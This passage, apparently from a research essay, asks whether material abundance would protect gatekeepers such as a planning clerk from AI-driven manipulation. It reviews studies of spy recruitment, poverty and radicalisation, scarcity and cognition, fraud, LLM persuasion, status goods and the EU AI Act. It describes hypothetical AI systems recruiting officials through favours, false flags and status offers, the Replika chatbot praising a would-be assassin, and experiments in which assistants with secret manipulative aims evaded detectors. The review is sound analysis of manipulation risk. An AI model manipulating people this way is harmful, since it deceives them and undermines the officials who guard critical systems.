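The friendship probably mattered because favours create a sense of obligation. Herbig describes how a researcher named Burkett applied the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on influence to the recruitment of spies. A recruiter does someone a small favour, the person feels they ought to return it, and the exchanges gradually grow until they include secrets. An AI assistant that had spent a year helping an engineer with her work could ask for something in return without ever having paid her.

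This kind of recruitment takes a lot of time. Kuo spent about two years on Bergersen and could befriend only a few officials at once, whereas an AI system could hold patient, personal conversations with hundreds. The system couldn't take them to Las Vegas, but its user could pay for the trip.

### Loyalty and belief

Some people spy without being paid. Gwendolyn and Walter Kendall Myers, an American couple, took no money for the secrets they passed to Cuba over three decades. They believed in the Cuban revolution, so wealth would not have given them a reason to stop.

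A strong belief is a vulnerability only when someone can use it to get a person to do things they would reject if they understood the situation. In a false-flag recruitment, for example, a recruiter who wants secrets from an environmentalist can pretend to represent an environmental group, and the trick works better the more the environmentalist cares about the cause. If the Myerses had examined their loyalty to Cuba and stood by it, that loyalty was not a vulnerability in this sense, because Cuba was making use of what they really valued, however much harm they did to their own country.

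An AI system could learn a gatekeeper's beliefs from her public writing and then pose as someone who shares them. The most dependable defence would be a way to verify who is asking, since neither a larger income nor weaker convictions would be a good substitute.

### Does poverty produce terrorists?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Al Gore, George W. Bush and many others called for aid or education to reduce terrorism. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) found little evidence that poverty or lack of education causes terrorism.

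"Education, Poverty and Terrorism" compared 129 dead fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, with other Lebanese people aged 15 to 38. Poverty was slightly less common among the fighters, at 28 per cent compared with 33 per cent, but the poverty data covered only 50 fighters and the gap could be due to chance. The fighters were also better educated, with about 47 per cent having gone to secondary school or beyond, compared with 38 per cent of the population.

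Opinion polls showed a similar pattern. In a December 2001 survey of 1,357 Palestinians, 90 per cent of students supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 74 per cent of unemployed people. Krueger and Malečková also traced the nationality of people who carried out international attacks. Poor countries produced somewhat more attackers, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for civil liberties, which tend to be fewer in poor countries. They suggest that terrorism is mainly a response to political conditions and to long-standing feelings of indignity and frustration.

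Krueger and Malečková call their data "sketchy", and much of it comes from one region. Another problem is that armed groups choose their members. A Hamas leader told Nasra Hassan, a United Nations relief worker, that crowds of young men were asking for suicide missions and the group could select only a few. If such groups prefer educated recruits, their members will be better off than average even if poverty makes more people volunteer. Comparing Hezbollah's members with the general population therefore shows whom the group accepted, but much less about who wanted to join. An influencer looking for gatekeepers would also be selective, so its recruits might be well off for the same reason.

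Later reviews of richer countries also suggest that income matters little. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combined 127 studies with samples from 20 OECD countries. Social and demographic factors tended to have the weakest links with radical attitudes and behaviour. The strongest links were with psychological factors and predictors of ordinary crime, such as low self-control and a criminal record. *Is radicalization a family issue?*, a review of research on families, found that people from better-off families were less radical, but the correlation was only about −0.03, which accounts for less than a tenth of one per cent of the differences between people.

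Unemployment may be more important than income. Wolfowicz and colleagues found that its link with radical behaviour was significantly stronger in Europe than elsewhere. This fits DeLong's concern about people who lose their role in society, which could happen under material abundance too. But most of the studies observed people at a single moment, so they can't show whether unemployment made people radical or something else caused both.

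Wages probably matter more where people are very poor. For *Journey to Extremism in Africa* (2023), the United Nations Development Programme interviewed more than 1,000 former members of armed extremist groups. A quarter of those who had joined voluntarily gave the chance of a job as their main reason, a larger share than gave religion. Material abundance could deprive such groups of many recruits, even if it did little to deter the students and engineers who join for other reasons.

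### Do secure people turn to causes?

Security might also change what people care about. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up in prosperity and peace give less priority to money and order, and more to "postmaterialist" goals such as self-expression, belonging and a say in decisions. He reasoned that people most value what is scarce, and that priorities formed in youth tend to last. A society that becomes rich should therefore change gradually, as younger generations replace older ones.

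Inglehart's best-known test asked people to choose the most important goals for their country from a list of four: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. Those who chose the last two counted as postmaterialists. In Western Europe, younger people chose them more often than older people.

Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt objected in 1991 that this list includes inflation but not unemployment. In the early 1980s, inflation fell in much of Europe while unemployment rose. People worried about jobs had no matching goal to choose, so some chose free speech or more say in government instead. The survey then recorded them as postmaterialists, although they felt less secure.

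Another critic, Scott Flanagan, argued that Inglehart had conflated how much people care about material things with whether they prefer liberty or authority. Someone can care little about money and devote their life to a strict religion or to the nation. If Flanagan is right, abundance could leave people with more energy for causes without making those causes more liberal or peaceful.

Neither side showed that postmaterialists are easier to manipulate. People who want more say in government may be quick to notice when someone is trying to manipulate them. Still, a recruiter in a rich society would probably find more people looking for a cause and fewer looking for a wage.

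### Chatbots and extremism

In the best-known case of a chatbot encouraging political violence, the attacker wanted revenge, not money. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II to avenge a massacre that British troops carried out at Amritsar in 1919. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed. A judge sentenced Chail to nine years in 2023.

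Chail was mentally ill and had thought about an attack before he created the chatbot Sarai, so it did not recruit him, and he might have gone to Windsor without it. Nobody had designed Sarai to encourage violence, but it gave him approval, which a lonely person can lack at any level of income.

Users of the website Character.AI have built chatbots that imitate extremists. Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, described in 2024 trying several of them, including one that posed as a leader of the Islamic State group and tried to recruit him. Hall was only testing the site, so his experience shows that users could build such a recruiter, but not that it would persuade anyone.

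The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are stronger evidence that AI can influence behaviour, because an AI model changed what people believed and did. But a choice in a short experiment is a much smaller step than joining an armed group or betraying an employer, which people usually do after months of contact. To measure that risk, researchers would have to follow people through long relationships with AI systems and record the systems' requests and the payments people received.

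## Deception, persuasion and the effect of poverty on judgement

Money could help the planning clerk spot a forged inspection report if it left her less worried. Researchers have often tested a version of this idea, mostly by comparing how well people think when they are short of money and when they are not. If being short of money impairs people's thinking, material abundance might make them harder to deceive as well as harder to bribe.

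### A car repair and a sugarcane harvest

The best-known evidence comes from *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013). The paper argues that money worries use up mental capacity, so someone wondering how to pay the rent has less left for everything else.

In the first experiments, shoppers at a New Jersey mall imagined that their car needed a repair, which cost $150 for some and $1,500 for others. While they thought about how to pay, they took two tests. One was Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common part of IQ tests, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. The other measured self-control by having them quickly press a key, often the opposite of the one that came naturally.

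The poorer half of the shoppers did about as well as the richer half when the repair was cheap, but much worse when it was expensive. The richer half's scores hardly changed. Large numbers alone did not explain the gap, because it disappeared when the same figures came up in problems that had nothing to do with money. Paying shoppers 25 cents for each correct answer did not remove it, and the poorer shoppers, who presumably needed the money more, earned 18 per cent less.

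These experiments had only about 100 people each, and the researchers had deliberately reminded them of their finances. To see what happens without a reminder, Mani and colleagues tested 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, who are paid once a year. Shortly before the harvest, 99 per cent of the farmers had loans and 78 per cent had recently pawned something. Afterwards, 13 per cent had loans and 4 per cent had recently pawned something.

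The same farmers solved an average of 4.35 of 10 Raven's puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. They also finished a test of self-control about 10 per cent faster after the harvest. Mani and colleagues estimated the effects at roughly 13 IQ points, similar to losing a night's sleep.

Tiredness or anxiety about the crop before the harvest probably doesn't explain the farmers' better scores afterwards, because the results were much the same for the 316 who had already finished harvesting when they took the first test and were only waiting for payment. Practice probably doesn't explain them either, because another 100 farmers who took the tests only after the harvest did about as well on the puzzles as those taking them for the second time.

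How far this applies under abundance depends on how poverty is defined. Mani and colleagues define it as a gap between people's resources and what they see as their needs. Someone whose perceived needs kept pace with their income, as Keynes thought relative needs might, could therefore be as distracted as before.

### Before and after payday

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, looked for the same effect in the United States and did not find it. They surveyed 3,821 people with household incomes of $40,000 or less, and randomly assigned each person a survey that opened either about a week before payday or just after it. The median person surveyed before payday had about a third less in the bank, and had spent 20 to 33 per cent less in the past week, than the median person surveyed afterwards.

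The two groups did equally well on tests of attention, memory and reasoning. Carvalho and colleagues gave the larger of their two samples a version of the farmers' self-control test. The Americans were 0.3 per cent faster before payday, which is no real difference, whereas the farmers had been 19 per cent slower before the harvest. The sample was large enough to detect an effect a tenth the size of the farmers'.

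Two of the other results are more directly relevant to manipulation. People often choose differently between the same two medical programmes depending on whether the description mentions lives saved or lives lost, so a manipulator can influence the choice through wording. People surveyed before payday were no more sensitive to such wording than people surveyed after it. They were also no more likely to believe that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely, a mistake that keeps many gamblers playing.

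Being short of cash made people keener on immediate money. The participants divided $500 between an earlier payment and a later one that included interest. When the earlier payment came that same day instead of in four weeks, people surveyed before payday moved $10.60 more into it than people surveyed after payday. But they were no more inclined to put off work, so the cause was probably a shortage of cash rather than worse planning. A cash offer timed for the days before payday could therefore work even on people with good judgement.

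A payday is a much smaller event than a harvest, which may explain part of the disagreement. Carvalho and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing how much people spent. Among the farmers, a 10 per cent increase in spending went with responses about 6 per cent faster. The larger American sample rules out an improvement of more than about 0.4 per cent for the same increase. But spending is a poor measure of what changed for the farmers, because most of them got out of debt, while Americans usually have the same debts the day after a regular pay cheque.

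### What survived further testing

An experiment in Odisha, in eastern India, comes closer to measuring the effect of clearing debts. For *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) hired 408 poor men to stitch leaves into disposable plates for two weeks, all for the same fixed sum per plate. Some received most of their wages four days before the end, while the others received everything on the last day. The men paid early were soon more than three times as likely as the others to repay a loan.

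From the next day, they made 6.9 per cent more plates than the others. They also seemed to make fewer careless mistakes, which the researchers measured by secretly checking the plates for extra leaves and for holes left by removed stitches. The drop in mistakes could be chance for the group as a whole, but it was clearer among the poorest men. When Kaur and colleagues raised the payment per plate in a separate comparison, the men worked faster but no more carefully, so greater effort probably doesn't explain the improvement in care.

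Being paid a few days sooner for work they had already done made none of these men richer than the others, so the benefit seems to have come from escaping an immediate shortage.

Many other claims about the psychology of scarcity have replicated poorly. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 studies from this literature with two and a half times as many participants as the originals. All 20 original studies had found a significant effect, but only four of the replications did, and six had results in the opposite direction. Three of the four successful replications reminded people of a lack of money and then asked them to make a financial or consumer choice. The replications found little sign that such reminders affected thinking in general.

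The audit included only studies that researchers could run online, so it did not retest the farmers. Real debt is also likely to affect people more than a writing exercise about debt. A letter in the same journal, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023), disputed the audit's description of the field.

*The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 studies of real changes in people's resources, with about 30,000 participants in total. On average, having more money improved test scores by 0.06 standard deviations, or about one IQ point. The data were only 1.35 times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, so they barely distinguish between the two. Studies of unconditional cash transfers moderately supported an effect and payday studies moderately supported no effect, though both conclusions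 depended on choices in the analysis.

The gap is much larger when researchers simply compare people who have more and less money. De Almeida and colleagues, in *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance*, found a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, or about six IQ points, mostly from comparisons of this kind. Szecsi and colleagues found that education accounted for about 60 per cent of it. This suggests that abundance might improve people's thinking more by giving children better schooling than by giving people more money, and that the gains from schooling would take a generation.

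As with crime, relieving a severe shortage therefore probably improves thinking a little, at least among very poor people, and there is little sign that further wealth does. This evidence bears only indirectly on deception, because Mani, Carvalho, Kaur and their colleagues measured attention and reasoning, not whether anyone could spot a lie. A rested, debt-free clerk might solve one more puzzle in ten and still accept a good forgery, because the only way to detect it is to phone the inspector.

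### Who loses money to fraud

The harm fraud does to a person depends on how likely they are to be deceived, how much they lose, and how much that loss hurts them. Wealth can raise some of these and lower others.

Suppose one person has £1,000 and loses half of it to a fake landlord, while another has £1 million and loses a tenth of it to a fake investment fund. The second person loses 200 times as much money. But if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, as in earlier sections, the first person's wellbeing falls more than six times as much (0.69 compared with 0.11). Totals of money stolen mostly reflect losses like the second person's, so they can miss most of the harm.

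The effect of poverty also depends on the type of fraud. Advance-fee loan scams work only on people who want a loan and fake job offers only on people who want a job, while investment fraud requires victims with savings. When AARP, an American organisation for older people, surveyed known fraud victims in 2011, victims of investment fraud tended to be richer and better educated than average, while victims of fake lotteries tended to be poorer and less educated. Education evidently does not protect people from every kind of fraud, and it may make some people overconfident about investments.

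The chance of losing money to fraud and the size of the loss can change in opposite directions with age. Among people who reported fraud to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024, those in their twenties were more likely than those in their seventies to say they had lost money, but the older people who lost money typically lost more. Older people often have more savings and less income than younger people, so figures on fraud by income alone can mislead. The Commission's figures also leave out people who never discovered the fraud or were too ashamed to report it.

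Material abundance would probably remove much of the fraud that depends on need and make the remaining losses less harmful. If the person with £1,000 were sure of receiving another £3,000 over the next few weeks, losing £500 would lower their wellbeing by about 0.13 instead of 0.69. This protection holds only if the victim cannot sign away the future payments. A fraudster who persuaded someone to redirect a guaranteed income could steal more than most people have in savings today.

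### Why wealth attracts fraudsters

A fraudster who has to choose targets will prefer people with more to take. If a con artist spends 40 hours on each person, could earn £20 an hour elsewhere, and succeeds with one person in 50, each success costs £40,000 in forgone wages, so anyone with less than that to lose is not worth approaching. Being poor protects people from this kind of fraud, much as Galbraith thought hunger protected people from advertising.

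AI reduces that protection. If an AI system could hold the same conversations for £1 per person, with the same success rate, each success would cost only £50, and nearly everyone would be worth approaching. General abundance would add to the problem by giving more people something to lose. It would probably also make the human con artist's time more expensive, but not necessarily the AI's.

Abundance could also reduce fraud if potential fraudsters had enough money and did not want more. The crime evidence gives only limited reason to expect this, since lottery winners did not commit noticeably fewer crimes for financial gain. Some deceivers, such as the recruiter Kuo, want secrets or access rather than their victims' money. The value of a gatekeeper's password depends on what it gives access to, not on the gatekeeper's wealth. It is also unclear whether a large income protects people from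 romance scams, which exploit loneliness.

### AI against champion debaters

An AI system may not need to lie if it can argue better than people can. The evidence on whether it can has changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies of models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. In several of those studies, the AI wrote only a single message.

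*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in full conversations. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

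The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best could win £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI. The table gives the average change in opinion, in points, compared with the neutral chat.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
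| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours of this, the debaters used more facts, but their small gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

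The AI lost its lead and tied almost exactly with the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, the number of factual claims in an average conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number closely tracked how far people changed their minds.

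Much of this is persuasion in the narrow sense, because participants received information they could in principle examine. But they were bad at telling which of it was true. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also associated with about as much opinion change as true ones. If the AI sent the planning clerk 37 claims about the substation, she could not easily check them all before replying, and her salary would not give her more time to do so.

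A time limit or a second reader might help her more than money would. Her office could require a day's delay before anyone signs, or refuse submissions above a certain length. Such rules would remove the AI's advantage over a skilled human, but it could still persuade people, since the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Who is easiest to persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 participant characteristics changed the AI's lead over human persuaders, and only two clearly did. The lead was 8.7 points among people who initially disagreed with the proposal and 3.7 among people who already leaned towards it, perhaps partly because those who agreed had less room to move. It was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4.

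People can differ in how easily an AI persuades them even when its lead over human debaters is the same. Suppose an AI shifts poor people's opinions by 15 points and rich people's by 8, while a human debater shifts them by 9 and 2. The AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, yet it shifts poor people's opinions nearly twice as far, and a test of its lead would miss that difference. To learn whether wealth protects people, researchers need to compare how far the same AI shifts the opinions of people with more and less money, preferably by giving some of them the money at random.

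In the fourth experiment, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. This shows that AI can change what people do with real money, but £1 is too little to show how wealth affects the result, because poor and rich people can both easily afford to lose it.

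Experiments that give an AI a hidden aim come closer to testing manipulation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked an AI for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some assistants had secret instructions, for example to make people more favourable to risky investments. Shen and colleagues also tested four existing methods for detecting manipulative language, and the scores these methods gave did not track how far people's beliefs moved. A filter that flags manipulative phrases could therefore miss the conversations that influence people most.

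The participants' incomes varied widely, but the researchers did not change anyone's income, so the experiment can't show what effect more money would have. The questions people asked may be a better guide. Only people with spare money need advice on where to invest it, so wealth can lead them to consult an adviser whose hidden aim could harm them. Shen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems with hidden aims moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Giving the AI explicit psychological tactics made it only slightly more effective.

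### Outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence that AI changes people's minds on a large scale in ordinary life. Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid to read what the AI wrote. Most people would not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more in a mass campaign. Alexander Coppock and colleagues found in 59 earlier experiments that political advertisements had small effects, whatever the message and whoever received it.

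The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI did not donate a detectably larger share than the others.

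How reassuring this is depends on what the influencer wants. A party that persuades a voter in March needs the voter to stay persuaded until the election. The developer's AI needs the clerk to believe it only until she signs, and a swindler needs a victim to believe him only until the bank transfer goes through. In the last two cases, the immediate effect matters more than what remains of it ten months later. An AI system that talks to someone every day could also repeat its case before the effect wore off, though researchers have yet to establish whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

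Gatekeepers are also easier to reach, because the system needs only a few officials, whose jobs require them to read applications and answer questions. But those officials know more about their subject than most people, and they have colleagues and procedures that online survey participants lack. No experiment described here tested an AI's arguments on people making decisions they were professionally responsible for.

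### A law about economic situations

The European Union's AI Act treats poverty as a possible source of vulnerability to AI. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies if the system is meant to distort the person's behaviour substantially, or has that effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

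A lender that used AI to find people in desperate debt and push them into ruinous loans would be an obvious target of the rule. The Act's preamble lists people living in extreme poverty among those the rule protects. In a materially abundant society, few people would be that poor, so this part of the rule would apply less often.

It might do little for the people who remained vulnerable. A rich widower whose AI adviser steers him into a worthless fund is not vulnerable because of his economic situation, at least in the ordinary sense. Regulators could argue that bereavement is a social situation, but the wording is open to dispute. He would probably have a better case under Article 5(1)(a), which bans certain harmful uses of "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" whatever the victim's circumstances. Someone would still have to show that the adviser had deceived or manipulated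 him. That is hard if, as Shen and colleagues found, manipulative wording is a poor guide to how much a conversation changes someone's beliefs.

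## Status when goods are plentiful

Even if the planning clerk and all her colleagues had every material thing they wanted, only one of them could be head of the planning office. The top job is a positional good, a term from the economist Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His examples included houses with an unspoiled view, which are naturally scarce, and degrees, which help less in getting a good job as more people earn them.

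Suppose ten people work in the office, and everyone agrees on their ranking from first to tenth. The average place is always 5.5. If all ten incomes rise a thousandfold, the person in tenth place may become rich, but there is still only one first place, and the order can stay exactly as it was. If the clerk climbs from seventh to fourth, the people who were fourth, fifth and sixth each drop one place, so together they lose the three places she gained.

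People can compete over inexpensive things. Henderson, in *What is social status*, retells a 1959 study of bank executives who each kept one good fountain pen on their desk. Then one man put out two, another copied him, and soon somebody had three, in a contest that cheaper pens would not have ended.

How much it hurts to come tenth depends on what the tenth person misses out on, which abundance could change, and on how much people mind ranking below others regardless of what they miss out on.

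### Status that money buys and status that people give

Psychologists usually distinguish status from wealth and power. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define it as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone because that person seems useful to them. A boss who got the job through an uncle, for example, can have power over staff who don't respect him.

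Money can bring status, but only to people who have more of it than those around them, so being a millionaire doesn't impress other millionaires. In some groups money hardly counts. Anderson and colleagues cite a university research group, studied in the 1950s, where status depended mainly on technical skill and had no connection with income. Groups also respect people for their generosity and their connections. In the exclusive nightclubs that the sociologist Ashley Mears studied, getting in and drinking for free, rather than paying, showed that a guest mattered.

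Some people give up money for this kind of standing. Henderson met a poorly paid lecturer at Yale who had turned down a better-paid and more secure post at a less famous university because he valued Yale's name. This is only one anecdote, but it shows why the same man might refuse a bribe and still be open to an offer of a professorship.

If abundance narrowed the gaps between incomes, money would become a weaker source of status, and skill, virtue and connections would matter more. Someone trying to manipulate a clerk couldn't simply bribe her with respect, because the respect has to come from her colleagues. But people grant respect for the abilities someone seems to have, and they can misjudge those abilities. Anderson and colleagues note that a confident person can win status while being bad at the job.

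### Can people have enough of it?

Anderson and colleagues reviewed research from several fields and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental. People who are more respected tend to be happier and healthier. People also watch their standing closely and react strongly to losing it. These patterns appear across cultures, ages and personalities. Other psychologists disagree, and status is missing from some well-known lists of basic human motives.

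Even if the wish for status is fundamental, people could still satisfy it. Hunger is a fundamental motive, and a meal ends it for several hours. To show that status is different, researchers need evidence that people want more of it than others have, or that getting it doesn't reduce the wish for it.

In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tested whether people want more than others. They gave 226 students made-up ratings, supposedly from the other members of their group. Each student learned that they had a 4 or a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and that the others averaged a 4 or a 6. Students felt better when the others had lower ratings. Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4.

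The students believed that the ratings would help decide who led the group in a later exercise, and a tie at 6 gave them no better chance of leading than a tie at 4. The set-up itself therefore made relative position important, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that only relative status matters. In a second study, 715 people chose between imaginary groups and tended to prefer being above the others, even if this meant a lower rating for everyone, including themselves.

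The second study adapted a method that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway had used in 1998 with 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health. Solnick and Hemenway described two societies with the same prices. In one, the respondent earned $50,000 and others earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the first society, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others. Respondents cared most about their relative position when asked about attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least when asked about holidays.

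Economists summarise such choices with a number, γ, which measures how much of a person's concern is relative. If x is her income and a is everyone else's average income, her wellbeing depends on

x / a^γ

so γ = 0 means that she ignores other people's incomes, and γ = 1 means that only the ratio matters to her. Someone who prefers the first society has 50/25^γ > 100/200^γ, which simplifies to 8^γ > 2, or γ > 1/3. About half of the respondents were therefore above a third. For a person with γ of exactly a third, a tenfold rise in everyone's income is worth as much as a 4.6-fold rise in hers alone. She still gains a lot from general growth, though less than she would if she ignored her neighbours. But these were choices on paper, and nobody had to live on half an income afterwards.

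Evidence also suggests that having status doesn't reduce the desire for it. Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020), in *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive*, found that high status makes people want it more. Research at the University of Queensland, described in *The more you have, the more you want?* (2019), found a similar pattern among more than 175,000 people. Those of higher social class agreed more strongly with statements such as "I want to have high status in society". They also defined themselves more by what they owned, and the thought of losing it threatened their sense of who they were.

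People who badly want status may be more likely to reach a high social class, which could explain part of the survey result. The Queensland researchers also ran experiments that changed how people saw their own class, and got similar results.

Both projects compared people who stood higher with people who stood lower. Growth that makes everyone richer changes nobody's rank, so these findings don't imply that abundance would make people crave status more. The findings are more worrying for gatekeepers, because many of them already have respected jobs, and an official who has just won a promotion may want the next one even more.

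None of these studies gave people a large and lasting rise in status and then followed them for years. There is good evidence that people compare themselves with others, but much weaker evidence that no amount of status would ever be enough.

### Platinum cards in Indonesia

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people buy luxuries for their quality or for the impression they make. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) separated the two motives by working with an Indonesian bank. The bank's platinum credit card normally required an income of about $35,500 a year, which put its holders in the top few per cent of the country.

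The bank phoned customers who had its gold card. It offered some of them the platinum card, and others a new gold card with all of the platinum card's benefits, including the higher credit limit. The new gold card looked just like the one they already had. Each upgrade cost an extra $26 a year.

| Offer | Customers reached | Share who accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platinum benefits on a gold card | 271 | 13.7% |
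| Platinum card | 281 | 21.0% |
| Platinum card, described as a reward for top customers | 283 | 23.0% |
| Diamond card | 51 | 21.6% |
| Diamond card, after hearing that platinum was now easier to get | 42 | 40.5% |

The platinum card's appearance raised acceptance by 7.3 percentage points. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the average customer valued the card's status at $15.50 a year. Part of the increase may reflect salesmanship, because the callers described the platinum card as elegant and said everybody would notice it.

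Separate data on 2,492 customers suggest that people did want others to see the card. Platinum customers made 18 per cent of their card purchases in places like restaurants and bars, compared with 11 per cent for gold customers with slightly lower credit limits. Platinum customers did not eat out significantly more often, and about half of them also owned a card that would have given them cash back.

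The last two rows of the table come closest to a test of abundance. The bank described a possible diamond card to 93 platinum customers and said it would differ from their own card only in its design. It also told some of them that it had lowered the income requirement for platinum, so people who earned less than they did could now have it. This nearly doubled the share who wanted the diamond card. With so few customers, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The callers were also unusually blunt, telling customers that banks now gave platinum cards "to nearly anyone". Still, as Hirsch's argument predicts, people who already had a status good were more likely to want something rarer when that good became more plentiful.

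Bursztyn and colleagues then tested whether people who feel better about themselves want status goods less. They had 405 people online write about something that had made them proud or about the last film they had seen. Everyone chose between a $500 voucher for Old Navy, which sells ordinary clothes, and an Armani voucher, at each of five values for the Armani voucher. When it was worth $400, 15.2 per cent of those who had written about a film chose it. The share was 8.2 percentage points lower among those who had written about feeling proud, and it was also lower at the other four values.

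There are reasons to be careful with this result. The exercise raised measured self-esteem only slightly, and among the people who wrote about films, those with higher self-esteem were no less keen on Armani. Armani's clothes may also simply be better made. But other experiments had similar results. Scientific American describes one by Derek Rucker and Adam Galinsky in which people who had just written about feeling powerless offered more money for products such as a fur coat. AlphaGalileo's *Fear of being abandoned can drive us to chase after social status* reports that people whom researchers had made anxious about their relationships had a stronger desire for expensive cars and homes. All of these experiments rely on brief changes of mood, though, much like the reminders of scarcity that often had no effect when other researchers repeated the studies.

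If the effect is real, it matters for abundance because self-respect is not a positional good, so one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. A society that gave people grounds for self-respect other than status might therefore make them less susceptible to offers of status. The effect is hard to reconcile with the finding that high status strengthens the wish for status, since respected people presumably feel good about themselves already. Perhaps they have less need of a fancy card but still enjoy rank and expect to get more of it.

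### Many rankings instead of one

The ten colleagues have only one first place because they all agreed on a single ranking. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people suffer least from comparison when a society has many things to be good at and no agreement about which matter most. Abundance could help by giving people more time for choirs, sports and online games, and by letting them leave a group that looked down on them without losing their income.

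Suppose the ten colleagues are ranked on ten unrelated abilities. Each person has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of coming first in none of them, so about 65 per cent would be the best at something. About 97 per cent would be in the top three at something. The average place in each ranking is still 5.5, so people gain only if they care most about the things they do well.

To some extent people already live like this. Anderson and colleagues point out that athletic ability is admired on a sports team but mostly not on a team of engineers, and that people tend to choose groups in which they have higher status. A person with several sources of respect also depends less on each of them, so the clerk's boss has less power over her through his contempt if her choir admires her.

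Rankings in different groups are related, though. If money or beauty impresses every group, the same few people will rank near the top everywhere. People can also lose their standing in a small group when outsiders do better. Nozick imagined a man in a mountain village who makes 15 of 150 basketball shots, while his neighbours make one. Everyone thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional star, comes to visit. The internet makes such comparisons constant, and AI could outperform everyone in the village. But people still compete at chess decades after computers overtook them, so many seem to care mainly about their rank among humans.

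A bigger problem is that some rankings determine who controls important things. Leading the choir does not give the clerk authority over substations. People who want to run a power grid or a research laboratory have to rise in a particular profession, and a manipulator interested in the grid will look for them. Having many rankings would probably make the average person harder to influence through status, but it would do less to protect the people who control these systems.

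How much people worry about rank also seems to depend on inequality. *Economic Inequality Increases the Preference for Status Consumption* defines status anxiety as concern about one's position in the hierarchy, felt as insecurity or fear of failure, and notes that people at the top have it too because they can lose their position. PsyPost's *Economic inequality fuels desire for wealth and status, reveals global study* reports on research that combined experiments with data from 73 countries and found that people of every class wanted wealth and status more where inequality was greater.

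Unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, so comparing them provides only weak evidence by itself, and the experiments could only mimic inequality briefly. If inequality does cause status anxiety, a society where everyone is comfortable but the owners of AI are thousands of times richer could have more of it than a poorer, more equal one.

### A prediction about what stays valuable

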